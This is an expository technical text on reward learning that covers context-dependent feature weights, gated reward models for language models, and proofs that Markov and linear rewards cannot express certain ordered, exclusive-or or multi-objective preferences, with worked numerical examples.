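Here v_j(∅) is the option's own utility, v_j({k}) is the effect of one other option, and v_j({k,l}) is the extra effect of two others together. This is the interaction expansion again, with the presence of other options in place of features. The pair term is a double difference:

v_j({k,l}) = u_j({j,k,l}) − u_j({j,k}) − u_j({j,l}) + u_j({j}).

The compromise effect corresponds to a positive value of this term, and the decoy effect to a positive v_j({k}).

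In this model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to its utility. Suppose y has utility 1 and x has 0.8, so y is chosen over x 55% of the time. If adding a decoy with utility −2 raises the utility of x by 0.5, the shares become 56% for x, 42% for y and 2% for the decoy.

As before, the result depends on how the state is described. If the state at the moment of choice lists everything on the shelf, and the reward can depend on both state and action, menu effects become ordinary interactions.

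### Calibrated features

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) argue in *Context Matters* that what people want often stays the same across contexts, while the importance, or saliency, of each feature changes. Their example is a kitchen robot that can pass over a cold stove but should keep away from a hot one. The owner values safety over efficiency in both cases, and the heat changes only how much distance from the stove matters.

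Learning therefore happens in two stages. The first stage adjusts each feature for context. The adjusted version, called a calibrated feature, is a function φ′ᵢ(φᵢ(s), s) that takes the original feature and the full state and returns a number from 0 to 1. If the feature is distance to a stove, for example, the function should return the same value at every distance when the stove is cold. A small neural network learns which parts of the state are relevant context for each feature, so nobody has to specify them. The second stage learns a linear reward on the calibrated features, with one fixed weight for each.

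The training data for the first stage come from what the authors call contextual feature queries. A person sees two states and says in which one the robot better respects a particular feature, given the context, or that the two are equal. For "distance to the laptop", an empty mug close to the laptop is better than a full one. For "distance to the stove", any two states with the stove off are equal. The network learns from these answers with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for comparisons:

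P(s₁ better than s₂) = exp(φ′(s₁)) / (exp(φ′(s₁)) + exp(φ′(s₂))).

"Equal" answers push the two values closer together. In the second stage, the person answers ordinary preference queries by saying which of two states they prefer overall.

The authors tested the method on a simulated robot arm at a table, in three settings:

- carrying a block of variable weight, where the features are height above the table and distances from the stove and the laptop;
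- carrying a cup of variable fullness, where the features are the cup's angle and the same two distances;
- carrying a utensil of variable sharpness, where the features are whether it points at a person, its distance from the person and its distance from the stove.

Stove heat also varied in every setting. A simulated person answered the queries using hand-written formulas. The formula for the distance between the block and the laptop was 2.5d² + 2.5(c − 1)² − 1, cut off at 0 and 1, where d is the distance and c is the block's weight, both scaled from 0 to 1. For a light block with c = 0.2, the value is 0.6 directly above the laptop and reaches 1 at d = 0.4. For the heaviest block, it stays at 0 until d ≈ 0.63 and reaches 1 at d ≈ 0.89.

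The baseline learns one shared representation from many training tasks, each with its own reward, and then learns the new reward on top of it. It was tested with 1, 10, 25 and 50 training tasks. Each method could use 100 queries to learn its representation when context affected one feature, and 300 when it affected all three. The score is how often the learned reward picked the better of two unseen states. The table compares the results for three affected features with those of the best version of the baseline.

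| Setting | Calibrated, 5 queries | Baseline, 5 queries | Calibrated, 10 queries | Baseline, 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 0.808 | 0.742 | 0.848 | 0.773 |
| Cup | 0.807 | 0.714 | 0.824 | 0.726 |
| Utensil | 0.793 | 0.754 | 0.823 | 0.775 |

When context affected only one feature, the advantage was larger in most cases, between 5 and 15 percentage points. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also report that their method needed about a tenth as many preference queries in the second stage to reach the same accuracy, not counting the initial 100 or 300 queries that both methods used.

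The simulations favoured calibrated features in some ways. The simulated person's reward was itself a linear combination of calibrated features, the form the method assumes. In the single-feature tests, the program was also given the identity of the context-dependent feature and used all 100 initial queries on it, while the baseline had to infer this from general preferences.

The method also had trouble learning that a feature doesn't matter at all in some contexts. The paper attributes this to random sampling, which can miss important regions. In the simulation, the stove counted as off only when its heat was exactly zero, and random values between 0 and 1 are almost never exactly zero.

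Twelve people then taught the robot their own preferences about a utensil's distance from a person and from the stove, answering 100 queries for each. They rated the original feature and versions trained on 25, 50 and 100 of their answers, without knowing which was which. On a scale from 4 to 28, the average ratings were 12.3, 19.4, 22.3 and 22.7. All three trained versions scored significantly higher than the original feature, and most of the gain came from the first 50 answers. The study shows that people can answer these queries usefully, but it didn't include the baseline method.

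The participants also wrote down what they wanted. For distance from the person, six wrote roughly that sharper utensils should stay further away. The others described five variations. For the stove, seven agreed that more heat should mean more distance. One of the remaining five wanted a fixed circle around the stove whatever the context, and another made an exception for when the robot holds a spatula.

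### Can a calibrated feature change sign?

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues specify that their network outputs a reshaped feature rather than a saliency factor, so a feature can be good in one context and bad in another. If context could only multiply a feature by a saliency factor a(c) between 0 and 1, the feature's effective weight under a fixed weight θ would be θ·a(c), which can shrink to zero but can't change sign.

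Let x be 1 for an open window and 0 for a closed one. A calibrated feature can equal x on a hot afternoon and 1 − x on a freezing night. With a fixed weight of 1, the open window scores 1 in the heat and 0 in the cold. An output between 0 and 1 can still represent harm, because a harmful feature lowers it from 1 to 0.

The driver's reward also fits if the calibrated speed is 0.75 at half speed and 1 at top speed on an open road, and 0.75 and 0 beside a police car. Multiplying by 20 and subtracting 10 gives the original rewards of 5, 10, 5 and −10. One calibrated feature could represent any reward with a limited range, since the full state is among its inputs. Separating importance from preference therefore has to depend on the questions people answer, because the mathematics alone doesn't do it.

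For a reversal, those questions become ambiguous. It is clear what it means for a robot to respect "distance to the stove", but much less clear whether a closed window on a freezing night respects the feature "window open". A person who thinks the question asks what suits the context would teach the reversal, and one who takes it literally would not. The experiments don't settle which would happen. In all seven simulated formulas, a given change in the original feature never helps in one context and harms in another. No participant described a reversal either.

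A feature that reverses with context can also be hard to reuse. Calibrated features are meant to carry over to new tasks with new weights. That is reasonable for distance from a stove, which matters more when the stove is hot in almost any task. But suppose a program reuses the driver's reversed speed feature for an ambulance, which should go fast everywhere. A positive weight slows the ambulance beside police cars, and a negative weight slows it on the open road. Two separate features, "speed with police nearby" and "speed with no police nearby", would work for both drivers, because each feature could have its own weight.

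### Letting the context set the weights

Another approach keeps the features and makes the weights depend on the context, so that r(s) = w(c)·φ(s). The reward is then linear within each context but not across contexts. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (2019), Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues learn a mapping from contexts to rewards and apply it to contexts absent from the demonstrations. They tested it on records of physicians treating sepsis. *Driving Style Encoder* (2019) uses a neural network to predict the weights of a linear driving reward from the current situation.

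The same idea is now common in reward models, the programs that score a language model's responses during training. The prompt serves as the context, and two responses to the same prompt share it. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built an influential example called ArmoRM, which works as follows:

1. A language model with 8 billion parameters reads the prompt and the response, and a linear layer turns its internal state into 19 scores, for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity.
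2. A small "gating" network reads only the prompt and produces 19 weights, all non-negative and summing to 1.
3. The final reward is the weighted sum of the scores.

Suppose one response scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and another scores 0.3 and 0.9. For a maths question, the gate might give helpfulness a weight of 0.9 and safety 0.1, so the first response wins by 0.83 to 0.36. For a dangerous request, it might use weights of 0.2 and 0.8, so the second wins by 0.78 to 0.34. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 83.6 for a conventional reward model built on the same base model.

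This gate can change the size of a weight but not its sign. If one response scores higher than another on all 19 qualities, it gets the higher total whatever the prompt. Wang and colleagues had a version of this problem, because most of their scores rose with the length of the response, so any non-negative weights would have favoured long answers. They fixed this by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the other scores before applying the gate, but those multiples are the same for every prompt.

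More recent systems often keep the restriction. *Mecellem Models* (2026) uses the same kind of gate on five scores for Turkish legal text, and in *Focal Reward* (2026), GPT-4o assigns non-negative weights to a list of grading criteria for each question. But in *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, people write criteria for each prompt with weights from −3 to +3, so a criterion can count against a response.

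A non-negative gate can still produce a reversal if the scores include opposites. With weight α on "window open" and 1 − α on "window closed", the open window gains 2α − 1 over the closed one, which is negative when α is below one half. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, get a similar effect by learning several reward functions from people's comparisons without naming them in advance. One can favour what another penalises. A gate then mixes their predictions:

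P(response a beats response b) = Σₖ fₖ(context) · σ(rₖ(a) − rₖ(b)),

where σ converts a difference in reward into a probability. To adapt the gate, the program raises the weight of whichever reward functions best predict about 50 labelled examples for each criterion.

Shen and colleagues tested this on RPR, a dataset in which preferences depend on a stated criterion. Their method reached an average accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.66 for a single reward function. The single function scored 0.88 on humour but only 0.33 on scientific rigour, which is worse than guessing. However, most of the advantage disappeared when they trained both methods on a much larger general dataset, where the scores were 0.81 and 0.80.

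Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) introduced RPR in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. They paired every comparison with a second context in which the preference reverses. A model that doesn't see the context must rank the two responses the same way both times, so it should be right half the time. The nine models they tested scored between 0.49 and 0.52 without the context. With a one-sentence criterion as context, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.90, and a smaller model they trained on such data scored 0.985.

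However, many of these reversals require only a change in the size of a feature's weight. One example compares two essays on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one about nutrition and history and the other about economics. A context that makes economics more important reverses the preference, even if facts about nutrition still count in an essay's favor.

Pitis and colleagues also tested whether models could reverse the sign of their preferences. They told the models that they wanted bad examples and that poor responses should get higher ratings. On a dataset called Preference Bench, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model agreed with the original preferences 88% of the time before the new instruction and 87% after it. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement fell from 85% to 31%, compared with the 15% it would have reached by reversing every judgement. Agreement fell from 91% to 29% for the researchers' own model.

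## Why can a sum of state features not say "first this, then that"?

Suppose a robot has two days to treat a bare wooden wall. Each day it can prime or paint the wall, and the owner wants primer first and paint second. The state records only what the robot is doing that day, with one feature for priming (A) and one for painting (B). This makes the preference history-dependent, because painting is the same state whether or not the robot primed the wall the day before.

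Without discounting, priming then painting has a return of w_A + w_B, and painting then priming has a return of w_B + w_A. No weights can separate them. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, write the return of any recorded sequence ξ as

R(ξ) = Σ r(s), summed over the states s in ξ.

A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so two sequences that visit the same states the same number of times have the same return under every reward on states, linear or not.

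### Does discounting help?

Discounting breaks the tie because the first day counts for more than the second:

- A then B: w_A + γw_B
- B then A: w_B + γw_A

The first return minus the second is (1−γ)(w_A − w_B), so the right order wins exactly when w_A is greater than w_B. But in that case priming on both days is better still. Its return is w_A + γw_A, which beats priming then painting by γ(w_A − w_B). With γ = 0.9, w_A = 1 and w_B = 0.5, the four possible plans have these returns:

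| Day 1 | Day 2 | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Prime | Prime | 1.90 |
| Prime | Paint | 1.45 |
| Paint | Prime | 1.40 |
| Paint | Paint | 0.95 |

A robot that maximises this reward primes the wall twice and never paints it. If w_B is the larger weight, the robot paints twice instead, and if the weights are equal, all four plans tie. Priming then painting is never the single best plan, whatever the weights and the discount factor.

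Discounting expresses a preference for having the better thing sooner. If someone likes dessert more than soup but wants the soup first, they would get weights under which starting with dessert scores higher.

The argument assumes that the robot can repeat A. If there is only enough primer for one coat, the robot can't prime twice, and the weights in the table correctly favour priming then painting. An observer might conclude from this robot's behaviour that a weighted sum was adequate, but would see that it wasn't once the robot had more primer.

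### Preferences that link one step to another

For a two-step plan that visits x and then y, any reward on states gives the value

V(x,y) = r(x) + γr(y).

This formula uses the same function r at both steps, and it adds the two steps together without any interaction.

Adding a clock to the state removes the first restriction. If the state records the day, an engineer can define the features "priming on day 1" and "painting on day 2", and giving each a weight of 1 makes the right plan score highest. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) includes a task of this sort called Timer. An agent moves around a plane with a treasure zone in it. Each step inside the zone subtracts 1 point up to step 50 and adds 1 point after that. The state contains only the agent's position, so a reward on states has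 to be the same for a given position early and late, but it could differ if the state included the time.

Their Key task is harder. The treasure pays nothing unless the agent has already entered another zone to collect a key. In a two-step version, let K be collecting the key, T entering the treasure zone and N doing neither. The plan KT is worth 1, while KN, NT and NN are all worth 0. But for any reward that adds up over steps,

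V(K,T) − V(K,N) − V(N,T) + V(N,N) = 0,

because each step's reward appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This is the double difference again, with time steps in place of features. It stays zero under any discount factor, and even if a clock allows a different reward function at each step. The Key task needs it to be 1.

Several other common preferences fail the same test:

- **Never twice.** A patient needs one dose of a medicine, on either day, and two doses are harmful. If no dose is worth 0, one dose 1 and two doses −1, the double difference is −1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −3. A reward on states that favours one dose over none also favours two doses over one.
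- **Diminishing returns.** A tourist gets 1 point from a first visit to a viewpoint and 0.5 from a second, for a double difference of 1.5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −0.5. A discount factor of 0.5 gives the correct total for visits on both days. But it also cuts the value of a first visit on day two to 0.5, because discounting depends on the date and not on the number of earlier visits.
- **Balance between two totals.** A dog walker wants to walk two dogs equally often. Over two days, one walk each should beat two walks for the same dog. Walking A then B beats walking A twice only if w_B is greater than w_A, and it beats walking B twice only if w_A is greater than w_B.

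In Charger, another task from Early and colleagues, the treasure gives more reward the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone. Charging and collecting the treasure are complements, like the torch and batteries.

A Markov reward can also depend on the move from one state to the next, so it could reward going directly from priming to painting. That is enough for the two-day wall. It isn't enough if the robot has to wait a day for the primer to dry, because the move from waiting to painting is the same whatever the robot did before it waited.

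### Adding a memory feature

An engineer can add a memory feature m, equal to 1 if the robot primed the wall on an earlier day and 0 otherwise. The feature describes the wall's condition, and another engineer might have included it in the state from the start. The owner's preference would then not have been history-dependent.

Early and colleagues use a general version of this idea. They add a hidden state h, which a fixed rule updates at every step, and let the reward depend on it:

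h_{t+1} = δ(h_t, s_t, a_t), with reward R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}).

The hidden state can stand for a fact about the world that the state leaves out, such as whether the agent has the key. It can also stand for something about the person judging the behaviour, such as a mood that earlier events have changed.

Recording the right fact doesn't by itself make the reward linear. Let b be 1 when the robot is painting. Suppose that painting a primed wall is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. Then

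r(0,0) = r(1,0) = r(0,1) = 0 and r(1,1) = 1,

with m written first. These are the torch-and-batteries values, and the double difference is 1. A weighted sum w_m·m + w_b·b pays w_b for painting bare wood as well. It also pays w_m for every day after the priming, even if the robot never paints. To get the values right, the engineer has to add the product m·b as a feature of its own, with a weight of 1.

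Separate weights can still lead to the right plan by luck. With w_m = 1, w_b = 0.5, no reward for priming itself and γ = 0.9, priming then painting has a return of 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, while the other three plans have returns of 0.95 or less. But if there is no primer on site, a robot with the same weights will paint the bare wall on both days for a return of 0.95, although the owner gains nothing from it.

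If painting bare wood does damage, painting is good when the memory feature m is 1 and bad when m is 0, so no single weight on painting can fit both cases. This is a context reversal, with m as the context. Adding memory to the state therefore turns a preference about order into an interaction between features, and a linear learner needs a feature for that interaction too.

### The robot that has to dry off

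In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2017), Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues tried IRL on a task with an order rule. A robot moves around a grid and has to reach a recharge tile without touching lava. If it steps in water, it must visit a drying tile before it recharges. Judging a path requires two bits of memory. One records whether the robot is wet, and the other whether it has ever recharged while wet, since drying off afterwards doesn't undo the mistake.

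The researchers gave maximum-entropy IRL five demonstrations and five yes-or-no features: lava tile, water tile, drying tile, recharge tile and robot wet. Even with "robot wet" serving as a memory feature, the learned reward didn't lead an agent to do the task. An agent that looked only a short way ahead had no incentive to head for a recharge tile, and an agent that looked further ahead crossed the lava to reach one.

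They then learned a separate reward for each half of the task, one for recharging without touching lava and one for drying off before recharging. Combining the two was no easier:

- An agent that followed the average of the two rewards no longer avoided lava.
- Under the smaller of the two rewards at each point, a wet robot had no incentive to dry off or to recharge.
- Multiplying the rewards came closest, but it had faults similar to those of the reward learned for the whole task.

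The 2018 conference version of the paper describes a simpler test, with features for lava, recharge tile and "is wet", a discount factor of 0.69, and no water or drying tiles on the grid. The learned reward worked on that grid, but when the researchers removed one recharge tile, the agent went through the lava. A weighted sum gives lava a finite penalty, which the agent weighs against the delay of a safer route. At this discount factor, a reward three steps away keeps 33% of its value, and one eight steps away keeps only 5%. Removing a nearby recharge tile can therefore make a shortcut through lava score higher than the safe route. The failure comes from treating a prohibition as a finite penalty. It doesn't involve order, because the grid had no water to dry off from.

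Under a weighted sum of state features, whether the robot follows the drying rule can depend on the length of the detour. Suppose each step on a recharge tile adds 1 point and each step spent wet subtracts 1 point, with γ = 0.9. A wet robot beside a recharge tile can move onto it and stay there, scoring 1 − 1 = 0 at every step, or it can dry off first. If drying off takes two more wet steps and returning takes two dry steps, the detour scores about 4.7 in total, and the robot correctly dries off. If the detour takes six steps each way, it scores about −1.9, and the robot recharges wet.

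A larger penalty for being wet would correct the robot's choice on the second map. But for any fixed weights, there is some distance at which recharging while wet scores higher, even though the rule doesn't depend on distance. The missing feature is the product of "robot wet" and "recharge tile". With a weight of −1 or lower on that product, the robot gains nothing by being on a recharge tile while wet.

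The experiment is better read as an illustration than as a measure of how often IRL fails. In the published reviews from the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018), one reviewer called the paper's experimental support weak because the submitted version didn't report how an agent would behave under the reward learned for the whole task. After the researchers replied, the reviewer wrote that they had supplied most of the missing details. Another reviewer objected that the researchers had tested the method only on a toy problem.

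### Reward machines

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, give a standard way to write down the memory that a task needs. A reward machine is a finite automaton, meaning a device with a fixed number of internal states and a rule for moving between them. It consists of:

- a finite set U of machine states, with a starting state u₀ and possibly some final states;
- a transition rule, which takes the current machine state and the events that have just happened and gives the next machine state;
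- a reward rule, which gives the reward function that applies in each machine state.

A separate labelling function reports the events, such as "the robot is at the coffee machine".

In the running example of *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), a robot fetches coffee and mail in an office laid out as a grid. The robot's position alone doesn't determine its reward. Suppose the task is to get coffee and then go to the office. The robot starts at square (4,6), steps left to the coffee machine, steps back, and walks down two squares to the office at (4,4), where it earns 1. If it skips the coffee and walks straight down, it reaches the same square by the same last step but earns 0.

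A machine for the task "get coffee, then get mail" needs three states. It starts in u₀, where the robot has no coffee yet. In u₁, the robot has coffee but still needs the mail. The third state is the end of the task.

| Machine state | Robot reaches the coffee | Robot reaches the mail | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | Move to u₁, reward 0 | Stay, reward 0 | Stay, reward 0 |
| u₁ | Stay, reward 0 | End, reward 1 | Stay, reward 0 |

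A robot that visits the mail room, then the coffee machine, then the mail room again earns rewards of 0, 0 and 1. If it stops after the first two visits, the reward machine is still in u₁ and the robot has earned nothing.

The reward depends on history if the state is only the robot's position s, but adding the machine state u makes it Markov. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that the pairs (s,u) form an ordinary Markov decision process, so standard reinforcement learning can find the best policy. That policy must depend on the machine state, because the robot in the corridor should turn one way when it needs coffee and another way when it needs mail.

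On the pairs, the reward is also linear in a suitable feature. Let x(s) be 1 in the mail room and 0 elsewhere, and let y(u) be 1 in u₁ and 0 otherwise, where u is the machine state just before the current event updates it. Then

r(s,u) = x(s)·y(u),

which is a single feature with a weight of 1. Weights on x and y separately would not do, for the same reason as with the wall. An indicator for every pair of position and machine state would also work, but indicators for pairs of an event and a machine state are far fewer. There are four here, for two events and two unfinished states, and three of them have a weight of zero.

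Someone who can describe a task in words may not need to write its reward machine by hand. In *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the reward machine from a plain description, and a second model detects from images which events have happened. Because the second model makes mistakes, the program keeps a probability for each machine state instead of choosing one.

### How much has to be remembered?

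A fixed sequence of k subtasks needs k + 1 machine states, one for each number of subtasks completed, from 0 to k. The count is the same when a subtask repeats. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reaching a, then b, then a again, which takes four states, including the end state.

The machine may need more memory if the robot can choose the order of its subtasks. If the robot in the office task can collect coffee and mail in either order before delivering them, the machine has to distinguish four situations: nothing collected, coffee only, mail only, and both. With k subtasks there can be up to 2ᵏ situations, one for each set of subtasks already done. Ten subtasks need 11 states in a fixed order, but up to 1,024 if the order is free. Levina and colleagues add that a program may have to try up to k! orders to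 find the quickest, which is 3,628,800 for ten subtasks.

There can be far fewer weights than states. If someone gives 1 point for the first completion of each of k subtasks, the machine still has to record which ones are done, but k features of the form "doing subtask i, which is not yet done" are enough to make the reward linear.

For the dog walker, the machine must remember the difference between the two totals, which can grow without limit. A reward machine has a fixed number of states, so it can't store an unlimited count. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to the machine. In the paper's example, an agent must observe the letter A some number of times, which varies between episodes, then B, then C exactly as often as A. Two non-terminal states and one counter are enough. The counter goes up by 1 at each A and down by 1 at each C, and the agent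 earns its reward when the count returns to zero. If an episode has at most H steps, though, the dog walker's difference lies between −H and H, so a machine with 2H + 1 states can record it without a counter.

Putting the entire history into the state would cover every case, but the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. A robot with four possible moves has about a trillion sequences of 20 moves. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the full history is rarely necessary because the engineer knows the reward and can add just the memory it needs. In IRL, as Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia point out, the program has to infer the reward, so nobody can assume in advance which part of the history matters.

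Demonstrations can contain clues that order matters. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an observer knows only that a robot avoids lava and wants to recharge. The robot slips into water, goes out of its way to a drying tile, and then heads towards a recharge tile. A need to dry off before recharging would explain the detour, which the two known goals do not.

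## Would any reward on the current state be enough?

Adding a feature for having both a torch and batteries lets a weighted sum express a preference for having them together, but no feature of the current state can express a preference for priming before painting if the state doesn't record whether primer was applied.

Allowing any Markov reward, rather than only weighted sums of features, separates the two kinds of failure. A Markov reward can assign a separate number to each combination of state, action and next state. If no such reward can express a preference, the choice of features isn't the cause.

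Even a reward this flexible is linear in one respect. Let ρ(s,a) be the discounted number of times that a policy π takes action a in state s, on average. Then

V(π) = Σ ρ(s,a) R(s,a), summed over all states and actions,

where R(s,a) is the average reward for taking a in s. This is the earlier identity V(π) = w·μ(π), with one indicator feature for each pair of state and action. A Markov reward can combine the features of a single state in any way, but it can only add up what happens at different steps.

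### Always in the same direction

Abel and colleagues consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of paths. They prove that each kind includes some tasks that no Markov reward can express. To express a set of acceptable policies, a reward must score every policy in the set above every policy outside it. The rankings may leave some pairs unranked. A ranking of paths can express instructions such as "reach the goal safely in under 30 steps, or at least reach the subgoal in under 20".

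One of their examples is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction. The state is the robot's position, and the four acceptable policies are "always left", "always right", "always up" and "always down". Suppose the robot can start on any square. If "always left" and "always up" are both optimal, then left and up are both best moves on every square. A policy that goes left on some squares and up on others therefore makes a best move every time, so this unacceptable policy is optimal too.

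If the robot always starts on the same square and its moves never fail, a reward function can make it travel in a straight line. The function can reward moving left on the squares directly to the left of the start, moving up on the squares directly above it, and so on. This works because the robot's position shows which direction it chose. The four policies still don't beat all others, but only because a policy that would turn on a square it never reaches has the same value as one that would never turn.

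### Music in exactly one room

The other main example is an exclusive-or over policies. Suppose a robot alternates between the hall and the kitchen, starting in the hall, and in each room it can play music (action 1) or stay silent (action 2). Its owner wants music in exactly one room and doesn't mind which. V₁₂ is the value of playing music in the hall and staying silent in the kitchen, and V₁₁, V₂₁ and V₂₂ are defined similarly.

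The robot's actions don't affect its movements, so every policy has the same discounted number of visits to the hall, d_H, and to the kitchen, d_K. The values are

V₁₁ = d_H R(hall,1) + d_K R(kitchen,1)

V₂₂ = d_H R(hall,2) + d_K R(kitchen,2)

V₁₂ = d_H R(hall,1) + d_K R(kitchen,2)

V₂₁ = d_H R(hall,2) + d_K R(kitchen,1)

The first two lines contain the same four terms as the last two, so

V₁₁ + V₂₂ = V₁₂ + V₂₁.

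Suppose a reward makes both acceptable policies optimal, with value V\*. Then V₁₁ + V₂₂ = 2V\*. Neither V₁₁ nor V₂₂ can exceed V\*, so both must equal it, and all four policies are optimal.

A feature for having both would solve the problem for the tea drinker who wanted either sugar or honey. No state feature can combine the choices in the hall and the kitchen, because they never occur in the same state.

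Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, under which acceptable policies can have different values as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. An owner who objects only to music in both rooms has three acceptable policies. If those three had to tie, the fourth would tie with them, but under the looser standard a small penalty for music is enough. The looser standard doesn't help the owner who wants music in exactly one room, because V₁₂ and V₂₁ can't both be larger than V₁₁ and V₂₂ when V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂.

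Two rewards can do more than one. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, sets a minimum total for each of several rewards and accepts any policy that meets them all. For the exclusive-or, one reward is 1 for each use of action 1 and the other is −1, with minimum totals of 2 and −8. The discounted amount of music must then lie between 2 and 8. With γ = 0.9, this gives the right answer for all four policies:

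| Hall | Kitchen | Discounted amount of music | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Silent | 0 | No |
| Music | Silent | 5.26 | Yes |
| Silent | Music | 4.74 | Yes |
| Music | Music | 10 | No |

Miura proves that enough minimum totals can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from the unacceptable ones, provided that no acceptable policy has the same ρ as an unacceptable one. Policies that choose at random are harder to exclude. A robot that tosses a coin in each room has a total of 5 and passes, although half the time it plays music in both rooms or in neither. Its ρ is the average of those of the two acceptable policies, so it meets any set of minimum totals that they both meet.

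### Finding a reward, or showing that none exists

For any finite environment, Abel and colleagues' linear program can settle whether a set of acceptable policies fits a Markov reward. It works as follows:

1. List the acceptable policies and their "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state.
2. Compute ρ for each of these policies.
3. Search for a reward that gives all the acceptable policies the same value and puts them ahead of every fringe policy by at least ε, with ε as large as possible.
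4. If ε is positive, return the reward. If not, no Markov reward expresses the task.

Checking only the fringe saves a lot of work. With 20 states and three actions there are about 3.5 billion deterministic policies, but each has only 40 neighbours. The shortcut relies on the standard fact that any policy can be turned into an optimal one by changing the action in one state at a time, without ever lowering the value. A series of such changes that starts from an acceptable policy can't leave the acceptable set, because its first step outside would reach a fringe policy, which has a lower value. Some acceptable policy is therefore optimal. A series from an unacceptable policy to that optimum has to pass through the fringe, so the unacceptable policy scores no higher than some fringe policy.

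The same fact gives a quick check by hand. If a reward can single out a set of policies, you can get from any policy in the set to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without leaving the set. "Music only in the hall" and "music only in the kitchen" differ in two states, and the policies between them, music in both rooms and music in neither, are unacceptable, so the set fails the check.

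Abel and colleagues tested how common such failures are by running the program on random sets of policies, 200 for each data point. Most of the environments had four states and three actions, and so 81 deterministic policies. They varied the numbers of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, and how much the acceptable policies differed from one another. In nearly every condition, some sets fitted no Markov reward. The share that did fit was higher under the looser standard and fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

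The experiment shows that inexpressible sets also occur outside hand-picked examples. It can't show how often people have such preferences, because nobody chose these sets for a purpose.

Abel and colleagues prove that each of several environments can have a reward that expresses a given task, even though no single reward expresses it in all of them. This matters when reusing a learned reward in a new environment.

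### One reward for several objectives

People often have several objectives, such as safety and speed, each with its own reward. Let J₁, …, Jₖ be a policy's expected discounted totals under k such rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider rules that rank policies by these totals alone. They prove that if a single Markov reward produces the same ranking as such a rule, a weighted sum of the k rewards with fixed weights does too.

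The proof uses the fact that a policy's value under a Markov reward is linear in ρ. If two policies have the same totals J₁, …, Jₖ, the rule ranks them equally, so the single reward must give them equal value. A linear function that gives all such policies equal value must be a weighted sum of the totals, up to a constant. The ranking covers all policies, including those that choose actions at random.

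Suppose a dog walker has time to walk one of two dogs each day, and judges a policy by the expected discounted number of walks for whichever dog gets less. With γ = 0.9, always walking the first dog gives totals of 10 and 0, and always walking the second gives 0 and 10. Tossing a coin each day gives 5 and 5, which the dog walker prefers. But any Markov reward values the coin-tossing policy halfway between the other two, so it can't rank that policy above both. Skalse and Abate show that no Markov reward can express a preference for maximising the lowest total across objectives, unless one objective has the lowest total under every policy.

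Strict priority fails too. Suppose safety comes first and speed only breaks ties, and a robot can take one of three routes:

| Route | Safety | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

A robot that takes route A with probability 1% and route B otherwise has an expected safety score of 0.01. Strict priority ranks it above a robot that always takes route C. A weighted sum with weight w on safety and 1 on speed gives the same ranking only if 0.01w is greater than 1, so w has to exceed 100. If the probability is 0.1%, w has to exceed 1,000, and no weight is large enough for every probability.

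Always taking route A is still the best policy for any w above 1. In a finite environment, a large enough weight on safety also ranks all the deterministic policies correctly. But the weight needed depends on the environment, just as the finite penalty needed for lava does.

Skalse and Abate find a similar limit for attitudes to risk. Someone might prefer a certain total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually model this by applying a curve to the total, so that each extra unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate prove that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can reproduce such a curve over all conceivable paths. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already collected, which the current state may not include.

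They also discuss instructions about what an agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". In any one environment, a designer can work out which states allow a return and penalise the rest. But those states differ between environments, so no single reward expresses the instruction in all of them.

### Any single policy can be optimal

Most of these are failures to rank policies. Skalse and Abate point out that it is much easier to make a single policy optimal, as long as that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. A reward of 0 for taking the policy's action and −1 for any other action is enough. Following the policy then scores 0, and any departure from it scores less.

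Inverse reinforcement learning therefore can never prove that a Markov reward is inadequate from recordings of someone who always acts the same way in the same state. For example, a Markov reward can account for a robot that always plays music in the hall and never in the kitchen, even if its owner would have been just as happy with the reverse.

But the reward in this construction only copies the recorded actions, much as behavioural cloning does. It treats all departures from those actions as equally bad and gives no guidance in states the demonstrator never entered. Skalse and Abate require the whole ranking of policies to be right because a learning program is unlikely to find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward has to compare imperfect ones correctly.

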